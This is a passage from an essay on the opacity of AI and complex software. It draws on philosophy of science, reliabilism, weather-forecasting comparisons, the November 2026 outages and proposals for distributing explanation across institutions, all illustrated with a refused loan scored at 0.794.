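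These are small differences near the bottom of the scale, and hardly anyone thought they fully understood helium rain. It is also unclear whether people's ratings rise when experts understand or fall when experts don't. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, repeated the test with Chinese students and added descriptions that gave no information about what experts knew. The average rating was 2.88 when experts understood, 2.78 with no information and 2.60 when experts did not understand. Only the drop from 2.78 to 2.60 was statistically significant. So people may assume by default that somebody understands, and lose some confidence when they learn that nobody does. The students answered faster than the researchers had hoped, which makes the result less certain.

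None of these experiments involved AI. But if people do start from that assumption, an applicant who gets a score of 0.794 will probably believe that someone at the bank or its supplier could explain it. He has no obvious way to tell whether anyone can.

### Science with an oracle

Hardwig's physicists relied on people they could in principle question. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Hoda Heidari, a machine learning researcher, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University, ask whether scientists can rely on AI in the same way. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. People would use its vaccines, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or continue the work if the oracle were taken away.

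They assume throughout that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is for a community of people to share an understanding of how and why the world works and pass it on to new members. In their view, no individual has to understand everything, as long as the understanding is spread among humans who together can explain a claim, challenge it and keep the skills to do both.

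Heidari and Mohseni then raise the objection that scientists have always relied on things that only others understand, so trusting AI may be no different. They reply that when a scientist relies on a human expert, a member of the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When no human understands an AI system's output, the community has no such member. They accept a no in every row of the loan table, but they object to a column that contains only noes.

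Heidari and Mohseni also consider a tougher version of the objection, which is that scientists have often let their understanding lapse. Most physicists couldn't work out for themselves the theory behind their instruments, and most people who use statistical software couldn't do its calculations by hand. They answer that when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. Earlier tools also took over particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole cycle, including the checking.

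Their example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program. An AI system's proof might have no strategy that any person understands, even if another program has confirmed every line.

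The reply is good, but it depends on the word "usually". Heidari and Mohseni don't estimate how often understanding passed to someone else, and in many cases in the history of medicine there was none to pass on. They mention two such cases. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full account of how they work, and still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would allow such uses. They want scientists to label the finding as verified but not yet understood, and to say so whenever another argument depends on it.

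Heidari and Mohseni say that an AI system that understood its own results would not help unless people could learn that understanding from it. They apply a similar standard to themselves. Heidari discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the wording of the reply about lost understanding from points she supplied, and that she then edited it. In their view, what matters is whether they can defend the argument without Claude.

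The argument is harder to apply outside science. A bank exists to lend money, and it could accept a list of unexplained loan refusals from an AI system without failing at that purpose. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people need understanding to diagnose and correct failures in the systems they rely on, and this reason does apply outside science.

### Finding the fault

Several large systems failed within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email service went down on the 12th, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped takeoffs across the United States. According to an opinion piece by Ravi Venkatesan in the Hindustan Times, a software failure delayed United's flights on the 16th, and an internal update at Apple knocked out iCloud and Apple Pay on the 17th.

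Nobody has established that AI caused any of these failures. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft called its outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, suggests that emergency patching of flaws found by new AI models may have played a part, but he gives no evidence and says the failures may be unrelated. The failures still show what happens when ordinary software breaks and many people each understand a piece of it.

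Microsoft has explained its outage in some detail. In July it had changed the code on its gateway servers, the machines that pass users' traffic to services such as email, and the change caused no outage for more than three months. But it contained a defect that, under certain loads, made tasks inside a server queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker ones.

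Then, about 15 hours before the outage, the chat and meetings service Teams moved its traffic onto the gateway that also served email. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes this as a routine measure. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service for an unrelated reason. If traffic was shared evenly, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more. Microsoft had enough spare capacity for that, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). But at the American peak, the extra load set off the defect. Microsoft's systems sent users from the failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed too. In less than two hours, over 80% of the servers had stopped responding, so the rest faced at least five times their usual share of traffic. A safeguard that should have contained the failure didn't work, for a separate reason.

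The sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways the designers did not expect and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the design, however rarely they happen. He also warned that safety devices can make things worse by adding more parts that interact. Microsoft's rerouting of traffic, which normally keeps the service running, is an example.

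Perrow's argument is a problem for people who say that somebody always knew how each part worked. Microsoft probably had someone who understood the July change, someone who understood how Teams moved its traffic and someone who knew about the missing servers, but the failure came from the combination of all three. To cover combinations, the loan table would need four more columns, three for the pairs of parts and one for all three together. Even if the clerk, the developer and the manager each knew their own job perfectly, none of those four columns might contain a yes.

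Putting such knowledge together takes time. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that by 19:20 Microsoft had worked out that it was short of servers, not just facing a surge in traffic. It did not start reversing the July change until 07:20 the next morning, 15 hours after email had failed, and the disruption did not end until 16:10. By then some British hospitals had cancelled operations. One consultancy put worldwide losses at about $7 billion, which can only be a rough guess.

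Scattered knowledge doesn't account for all of the delay. Engineers had to write an update because their usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. Each server then needed five steps, including two restarts, and servers that came back too early collapsed again under the waiting traffic. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists the search for the defect among the reasons recovery took so long, but the public accounts don't show how many hours the search took. Venkatesan's explanation that repairs are slow because knowledge is spread across many organisations doesn't quite fit this case, since the gateway, the defect and the email service all belonged to Microsoft.

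Less is public about the FAA's failure. At about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November, overloaded switches and routers began to give inconsistent data, and controllers shut the affected systems down. Flights could take off again at 8:15 p.m., according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026), but by then planes and crews were in the wrong places, and airlines cancelled roughly 10,000 flights. Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Venkatesan points out that the FAA still uses floppy disks at more than 400 sites, and that the engineer who knows why an old system was built a certain way has often left without writing it down.

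Still, Microsoft could publish an explanation within four days, because people had written the faulty code and other people could read it. The repair required less understanding, since the engineers restored an earlier version of the code that had worked. The developer at the loan company could do the same with a trained model she can't explain. If its scores went wrong, she could test older versions one by one until she found one that scored correctly. The bank would then have a working model again, but it wouldn't know what had been wrong with the other one.

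## The view that a tested record can replace an explanation

A bank that goes back to an older loan model without learning what was wrong with the newer one may have done all it needs to do. Reliabilists would probably agree, because they hold that a good record of right results justifies trust in a process even if nobody can say how it works. On this view, it doesn't matter much if no one understands the loan model, as long as it keeps passing its tests.

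The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who set out the general theory in 1979, illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an erratic machine is just luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the reliable machine works to expect another good cup.

### Medicine and its bad explanations

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London applied this reasoning to medical AI. Critics wanted a diagnostic system's advice to be justified the way a structural engineer can justify the design of a bridge. London replied that engineers can do this because they know the relevant causes fairly completely, and doctors usually don't. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown. They also constantly adapt treatments to patients who differ from those in the trials, and they can't fully explain how they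 do it.

His better evidence concerns explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. Patients could follow and dispute this explanation, but it left them worse off, and clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

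London therefore thinks careful testing should take priority over explanation where causes are poorly understood. Suppose an opaque system misses 5 in 100 cancers and a simpler, readable one misses 8. Among 10,000 people with cancer, the readable system would miss 300 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for the extra missed cancers.

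In place of an explanation, he asks developers to test a system on several sets of data and find out when its accuracy breaks down. They should then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes. He wants regulators to approve it only for the specific tasks it has passed, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and hospitals to keep auditing it.

A well-known case shows why the restriction to specific tasks matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saves them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could see and correct. London says the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake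 would be to use it to decide who needs care. That seems correct, but a test against past deaths would have counted the network's predictions about asthma as accurate. Seeing that the test differs from the intended use requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. They argue that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system, since an accurate one saves nobody if doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a later article in the Hastings Center Report, adds that even a rough explanation after the fact can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team. London could accept both points without giving up much, since both defend explanations by their results.

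### What counts as a record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, develop a version of reliabilism for computer simulations. They accept Humphreys' point that no person can check every step of a large simulation, but they deny that anyone has to. In their view, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

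Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, not that the believer show it is. Durán and Formanek think this standard is too easy for science. They want researchers to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can build several different models and check whether these agree. They can cite the past successes and failures of their methods. They can also cite the judgement of experts, though Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself.

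Their example of agreement between models is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other followed whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher. This agreement is decent evidence about the timing, but it couldn't reveal a mistake in the starting conditions, which both simulations shared.

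Durán and Formanek don't say how much each source should count. Each source must also be justified, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. Even so, people seem to have managed in practice. *Living with Opaque Technologies* (Cacciatori, Fenoglio and Kazim, 2023) points out that scientists and engineers learned to use opaque simulations gradually, by trial and error, and that the handbooks still don't fully describe how organisations do it.

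Durán has since extended the account from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. Trained models are harder to fit into it. A simulation starts from written equations, and a programmer can check the code against them. The loan model has no such equations, so checking it depends almost entirely on comparing its outputs with what happens in the world.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasters can make that comparison every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, also runs a physics-based system and a machine-learning one side by side.

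The physics-based system, called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), starts by estimating the current weather. It takes a recent short forecast for the present hour and adjusts it to fit new readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. The result, called the analysis, gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a grid around the globe. The system then uses equations for how air moves, warms and carries water to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. Many clouds are smaller than a grid square, so the system uses approximate formulas for them.

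Nobody can follow all of the IFS's calculations, so it is opaque in Humphreys' sense. But a meteorologist who wants to know why it forecasts rain can find moist air rising over a range of hills in the forecast, and can argue with a colleague about whether that will really happen.

The learned system is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and its programmers gave it no equations of motion. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that models of this kind learn by stepping from one past analysis to the next. Training shows the model the atmosphere at one time and adjusts its weights until its output is close to the atmosphere at the next. To make a forecast, the model starts from today's analysis, produces the next state, and starts the next step from that output. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps.

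ECMWF put the AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It reported that the system beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. On 1 July it added an ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. The ensemble also had gains of up to 20% on many measures, though it runs at a lower resolution. ECMWF upgraded both versions in May 2026.

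"Up to 20%" describes the best results, and ECMWF was evaluating its own system. But a bad forecasting system would be hard to hide for long, because anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather a few days later.

ECMWF says, however, that the AIFS still depends on traditional physics-based forecasting for both its training and its starting conditions. It trains on analyses from the IFS and on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physical model. Each new forecast also starts from an IFS analysis. So although the AIFS has an excellent record, it still needs data produced by people who can explain the atmosphere.

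### Weather that has never happened before

AI models might be expected to do worst on record-breaking weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) raises this worry because the models learn from a few decades of past weather, whereas the equations of motion still hold when the weather breaks a record.

Early tests seemed to confirm this, but they mostly used single forecasts. Suppose the conditions on Monday allow a 30% chance that Friday will reach 42°C and a 70% chance that it will reach 36°C. A model trained to make its average squared error as small as possible will forecast 37.8°C:

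0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 36 = 37.8

If the local record is 40°C, this model forecasts that Friday will not break it, although there is a 30% chance that it will. The model may still have learned everything that could be known about Friday's weather. In an ideal ensemble of 51 forecasts, about 15 would show 42°C.

Which model has the better record also depends on how researchers score them. Suppose there are ten heat records in 1,000 days. One model gives 30 warnings and catches eight of the records, while a second gives six warnings and catches five. If researchers look only at the ten record days, the first model does better. If they count every mistake on every day, the second does better, with six mistakes (five misses and one false alarm) against 24 (two misses and 22 false alarms).

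*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that ECMWF's physics-based model forecasts record-breaking events much more often than AI models do. Zhang and colleagues (2026) had scored forecasts only where an extreme event occurred, which typically favours physics-based models. The AI models generally score better when false alarms are penalised more than misses. Despite these differences in score, the two kinds of forecast contained similar amounts of information.

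Other researchers have tried to remove the effect of scoring. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares how informative single forecasts are without penalizing models that tend to forecast too high or too low. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, did best in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed for record-breaking events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models that give probabilities. On extreme heat over land, these models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every forecast length, and missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* found similar results for most of the variables it examined.

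Newer AI models, at least, do not generally seem to fail when forecasting record-breaking weather. But a temperature that breaks the record in Manchester can be ordinary in Madrid, and the model may have learned about that sort of heat from Madrid. Forecasting a severe heatwave would be harder if the model's training data included no severe heatwaves from anywhere on earth. This matters because a warming climate may eventually bring weather that no place has had before.

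These tests also took a lot of work. Meteorologists had the thermometer readings and decades of experience in judging forecasts, and they still disagreed about which system was better.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes every one of *n* tests. If it fails on a fraction *p* of all uses, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

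(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, up to about 300 failures a day remain possible. There may be far fewer, or none, but the tests can't show that. The testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. A single failure in the original 10,000 tests would raise the bound from about 300 failures a day to about 470.

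Independent test cases are also hard to get. If a system correctly forecasts one heatwave at 1,000 grid points for five days, it has made 5,000 correct forecasts, but a sceptic could fairly count them as one. Loans from a single good year have the same problem, since a recession would affect many of the borrowers together.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the later uses. The failure rate *p* applies to a system only under certain conditions, and when these change, the old record may be of little use. Suppose 1% of the million daily uses start to involve a situation absent from the tests, and the system fails in half of them. It will then fail 5,000 times a day, even though the testers correctly calculated a limit of 300.

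The engineers of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, for example, reused software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software allowed. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, says that a formal check of the program would have found the error. That is probably true, but such a check requires somebody to read the code and ask what happens at higher speeds. Nobody could have learned from the software's record on Ariane 4 that speed was the risk. Nobody can read a trained network in this way, so its users may not know which changes should worry them.

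### Rare errors and too much trust

Counting failures also treats them all as equally serious, and Humphreys objected to reliabilism on this ground in a 2020 lecture. If a face-recognition program identifies thousands of suspects correctly and then places one innocent person at the scene of a crime, its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks people may have to stop calling it reliable.

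Durán takes the objection seriously and replies by distinguishing cases. An error may be a fluke, such as a passing hardware fault. He suggests checking for this by running the program again in similar conditions, because the same serious error is very unlikely to occur twice by chance. This works for a hardware fault, but it doesn't help much with the loan model, which will return 0.794 however often the bank runs it.

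He has a better answer for changed conditions. If a face-recognition program learned from uncovered faces and travellers start wearing surgical masks, its operators should suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone adapts the program. They needn't discard it, just as people don't give up on their eyesight because of a foggy day. This is sensible as long as someone notices the change, which is easy with masks but may not be with a shift in why people fall behind on their loans.

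Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, worries more about what a good record does to the people who rely on it. He begins with a fairly strong argument for deferring completely. If a system is right 95% of the time and a doctor 85%, a doctor who overrules it whenever they disagree will be right only 85% of the time, so she might do best to set her own reasons aside and accept the output.

Lange thinks this is dangerous with opaque systems. Their success may lead people to believe they are infallible, and since nobody can see what went into an output, users may assume that it already reflects whatever they know themselves. Suppose the loan applicant shows the clerk a signed contract for a much better job. The form has no box for it, so it isn't part of the model's input. But the clerk has seen the model do well for years and supposes that it somehow accounts for that sort of thing.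 If a human loan officer had made the decision, the clerk could at least have asked whether they had considered the new job.

A reliabilist can reply that a system with a record of 95% is wrong one time in 20, so anyone who concludes from that record that the system is infallible has misread it. Durán and Formanek explicitly allow for error, and London's view covers only tested tasks, so the clerk should notice that the model was never tested on job offers. Lange's own solution is fairly close to this. He thinks people should defer to a proven system by default, but stop when the question falls outside its tested domain, when the system shows bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they know something that it probably missed. He thinks few current systems meet the requirements, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

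The remaining disagreement is largely about psychology, and Lange offers no experiment showing how often people make the mistake he describes. A system's design may also affect how often they make it. He says that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt, but if 15 of 51 forecasts predict a heat record, a forecaster can see the uncertainty at once.

Reliabilism does not support trust that is unrelated to a record. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people often accept what chatbots write because it is fluent and sounds plausible. A reliabilist would object to this as much as they do.

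### Someone has to recognise a wrong answer

A record is a count of right and wrong answers, so keeping one requires somebody who can tell them apart. A forecaster can check a predicted temperature against a thermometer reading. A bank can count defaults, but only on the loans it made. In healthcare, Cacciatori and colleagues note, it is often difficult to tell whether a decision was correct.

The people who rely on a system can seldom test it themselves. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that those with a stake in a system, including the public, must assess whether it deserves trust rather than assume its results are right. A loan applicant can't run 10,000 trials, so he has to trust the testers. They need to know enough about lending to see when a score is absurd, and they may lose that skill if they stop making such judgements.

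Testers also have to know whether they are measuring the right thing. Durán discusses a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. The figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between one set of photographs and another, and nothing in the network reflected a theory of why people commit crimes. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind might well have given 95% again, so a person had to know something about crime to see what was wrong with the result.

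In another of Durán's cases, a program that doctors use to judge the risk that patients will misuse drugs, NarxCare, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. A doctor who looked through her medical history could have found this out. Durán accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of the program, so he would keep such checks for critical cases, such as accusations like the one against Kathryn. He calls this "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology", and it works only if the doctor knows what a normal history looks like and has time to read one.

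## The proposal to divide explanation among many institutions

Kathryn's doctor would have needed a long time to check everything behind her risk score, but the mistake was in one small part of it. Whoever dispensed the pets' medicines could presumably have said what they were for without knowing how NarxCare calculated the score. So perhaps nobody needs to explain a whole system. Different institutions could each answer questions about the part they know, and a person with a complaint could collect the answers.

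The result can be called a federated explanation, one that people put together from parts held by different bodies, none of which understands the whole. The term has no settled meaning. No single author made the proposal, but Zittrain, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Daniel Innerarity, the digital media scholar David Berry, the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, have each written or said something that fits it. They were mostly working on other problems, and both the combined scheme and the role it gives to the state are reconstructions.

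### Federated learning is a different thing

Engineers mostly use "federated" to describe a way of training models that can make explanation harder. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in hospitals. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, then sends back the changes to the weights but keeps the records. The server combines the changes, often giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and sends out a new version for the next round.

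Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 records, and training would change one of the weights by +0.02 at the first, −0.01 at the second and −0.10 at the third. The server takes the weighted average:

0.8 × 0.02 − 0.15 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0095

The weight goes up, although it would have gone down at two of the three hospitals. If the smallest hospital later gets poor predictions, the people who run the server can't look at that hospital's patient data to find out why.

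Hatherley and colleagues call federated learning in medicine a double black box because nobody can tell why the model gave its output, and nobody can inspect all the data that shaped it. Engineers sometimes explain an output by tracing it to the training examples that influenced it most, but this conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, which is to stop people from working out the training data from the finished model. Engineers can still estimate which facts about a patient affected the output, but if one hospital supplied bad data, they may never learn which hospital it was.

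This argument is based on how the method works, and very little measurement supports it. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies that combined the two, and only one had explicitly measured how federated learning affected the explanations. The review also found that pooling explanations from several sites produced a general picture in which the patterns at individual sites were harder to see.

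The loan applicant needs roughly the opposite arrangement, in which the bodies involved in refusing his loan can keep their records but have to answer questions about them.

### A register, and a public that asks

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) compares the best machine learning to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers any question with a stock phrase, except that the model's answers seem right every time. His balance sheet would record where people rely on such answers. He thinks people have little reason to worry about a model that invents pizza recipes, since they can just enjoy the pizza, but more reason to worry about one that makes health predictions.

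A register is of limited use if companies keep the underlying data sets and algorithms secret. Zittrain therefore suggests exploring a rule for those that reach a certain level of public use. Academics would hold copies, or the owner would place them in escrow with a third party, who would release them only on agreed conditions. Owners already accept similar bargains. Inventors have to publish an invention to get a patent, and people who renovate a private building may have to let the public see the plans.

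For the loan model, an entry might name the supplier, the date the bank started using the model and the number of people it scores each year. A researcher could take a copy from escrow and run it on thousands of invented applicants. This would deal with the supplier's secrecy, but the model would still consist of 50,601 numbers that nobody chose. Zittrain also doesn't say how much public use a model needs to reach the threshold. A model at one small bank might never reach it, though a refusal there is just as hard on the applicant.

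The proposal also requires people who want explanations. Berry (2023) argues in *Explanatory Publics* that a democracy must help its citizens ask why computer systems do what they do and demand an account from the institutions that use them. He calls this a social right to explanation, which is broader than a legal right. Without it, he expects people will find their institutions remote and inexplicable and eventually stop accepting their authority.

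Berry distinguishes an explanatory product from an explanatory process. If the bank gives the applicant a diagram, or a list of changes that would have lowered his score, that is a product. Berry prefers a process, in which the public could follow the decision step by step and argue about whether each step was acceptable. This suits the steps that people designed, such as the bank's cut-off, much better than it suits the network, whose steps are only multiplications. For that part of the decision, the applicant might do better with a product.

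Berry also points out that most explanations of complicated systems will be partial. Explainers leave out what they assume the listener already knows, and may be tempted to offer an account that persuades people without clarifying much. In a federated explanation, each institution gives only a partial account, so each faces this temptation.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

A register and a curious public don't determine who has to answer. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, derives the duty to explain from power. He starts from the claim that one person's power over others is in tension with their freedom, their equality with that person and their ability to govern themselves together. Good results alone don't remove the tension. The powerful must also follow proper rules and have the right to decide, and Lazar thinks they can't meet either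 condition if nobody can tell whether they do.

Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random and in secret, and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The town did choose the constable, but the constable can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that the passer-by has any reason to obey. So people who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a "reasonably competent" citizen to check that they used their power properly.

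The duty is owed mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person affected. An explanation must be available when somebody asks, but not every decision has to come with one. Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules the model applied, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result. They also need an audit trail that shows who made each choice and who authorised them to make it. Lazar doesn't think they need a detailed account of how a complex model works.

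Most of the items on Lazar's list are facts about people and procedures, which makes the division of explanation look much more feasible. A bank can say who chose the cut-off even if nobody can say what the network learned. Lazar uses the same point to answer the objection that human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer can show which procedure she followed and what evidence she had, although nobody can observe her reasoning directly.

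Lazar also answers London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. He says patients can tolerate an opaque treatment because researchers can test it in trials, and because patients have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests are close to their own. Bank lending partly meets these conditions, since a bank can test its scores only on the loans it made, and its interests differ from the applicant's.

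Whether a single bank "governs" anyone is debatable, since the applicant can try another. But if the other bank uses the same supplier, he will get much the same score, and the supplier has a kind of power that no loan officer had. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company behind it can influence decisions in many places at once.

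### How much each person needs to know

Even if the duties were settled, no one person could take in all the answers. Innerarity (2021), in *Making the black box society transparent*, argues that transparency has limits and that these systems are too complex for any individual to grasp, so people can comprehend them only collectively. Collective comprehension could mean that somebody understands each part, as in the loan table with a yes in every column. It could also mean that the group understands how the parts work together, which is much harder to achieve.

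Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which Weyl, who works at Microsoft Research, gave Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories, as an example of how to share out knowledge. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about making a car, so they gave each one carefully chosen information about the wider process and the worker's own place in it. Workers then found ways to improve their own step. Weyl calls the choice of information a bet on what is most relevant.

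The bet is safer in a factory than at a bank. If a manager tells a worker the wrong thing, the car doors don't fit and someone notices the same day. A loan applicant who gets the wrong three facts about his refusal may never find out. Making the bet in the factory also required someone who understood car production, and there may be no one who understands the network that well.

Tang would make the systems smaller. In *Metacognition, Compassion, and Symbiosis* (2026), a conversation with the Tibetan Buddhist scholars Geshe Thabkhe Lodroe and Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, Tang says that large language models contain two black boxes. The first is training, which blends together everything people have written, so nobody can say where a given judgement came from. The second is use, when each word depends on all the words before it. A human translator can point to a note showing that she chose a term on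 page 20 and wanted to stay consistent, but a model has no such note.

Tang proposes that communities train small models for particular needs. A model that only translates between English and Tibetan might need a billion weights, compared with a trillion for a general model, and would run on a phone. Each cultural tradition would have its own model, and other models would translate between them. Tang calls this arrangement a federation. Tang (2026) describes using one such model on a flight over the Middle East with no internet connection. It ran on a small computer that its keepers own, can inspect and can switch off.

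Those are real advantages, but a model with a billion weights still has about 20,000 times as many as the loan network, which already has too many to explain. A local model frees its users from a distant supplier's secrecy but doesn't remove the complexity. The translating models would also be opaque, so a dispute between two communities could depend on a translation that neither can check. Tang sensibly proposes judging any of these models by whether people need it less afterwards.

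The state's role is the most speculative. Governments already certify many facts that people would otherwise dispute, such as who owns a house or whether a petrol pump delivers a full litre. In a federated explanation, a public body could certify which version of a model the bank used on a given day, what data its developer trained it on and which tests it passed. Drivers can rely on a petrol pump's seal without knowing how the pump works. But they can't learn from the seal why petrol costs what it does, and a certified model could still give scores that nobody can explain. The arrangement would also be awkward whenever the state was a party to the dispute.

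### The refused loan, link by link

The applicant who scored 0.794 could then trace his rejection back through seven links, starting with himself. A typical chain might look like this.

| | Can explain | May withhold | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | His income, his debts, why he missed a payment | Debts he would rather not mention | He doesn't know which facts counted |
| Bank | What it entered, its cut-off, who approved it | The cut-off, so that people can't tailor their answers | It bought the score |
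| Credit bureau | Which records it holds and who sent them | How it turns records into a rating | It relies on lenders to report correctly |
| Software vendor | Which version ran and how the form became inputs | Its code and contracts | It licensed the model from someone else |
| Model developer | The training data, the procedure, the test results | The weights and the data | She can't say what the network learned |
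| Auditor | What it tested and what it found | Its client's confidential material | It tested what the client paid it to test |
| Regulator | The rules, and whether the bank followed them | What it knows about particular firms | It rarely looks into a single loan |

Suppose the bank refuses a loan to anyone who scores above 0.5, and the credit bureau's file on the applicant shows an unpaid phone bill of £38. The vendor runs the model again without the bill and gets 0.46. The applicant now knows that he would have got the loan if the bill hadn't been on his file. He asks the phone company and learns that it sent the bill to his old address after he moved. The company tells the bureau, the bureau corrects the file, and the bank reconsiders, all without anyone needing to understand the network.

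He makes much less progress if the bill was really his. He might reasonably ask why £38 should count for so much when he has paid his rent on time for nine years. The bureau says it only supplies the records. The bank refers him to the vendor, and the vendor refers him to the developer, who can tell him that the model performed well on 200,000 old loans. She can't tell him whether small unpaid bills really indicate trouble or whether the network has picked up something else that tends to go with them. The auditor has certified her figures, but none of the five answers, though all are honest, explains why the bill counted for so much.

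So the chain works well for wrong facts and poorly for doubtful rules. It still has some value, because wrong facts are probably a large share of the complaints that an ordinary person could win. But someone who has just been refused a loan has to fill in six forms, one for each institution, and each institution can truthfully say that the rest of the matter is someone else's responsibility.

### What European law requires

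European law already puts some limits on how institutions can pass the task of explanation to one another. The EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Its preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but lawyers disagreed about whether this made that right enforceable. Berry noted that it was uncertain whether people could get an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system.

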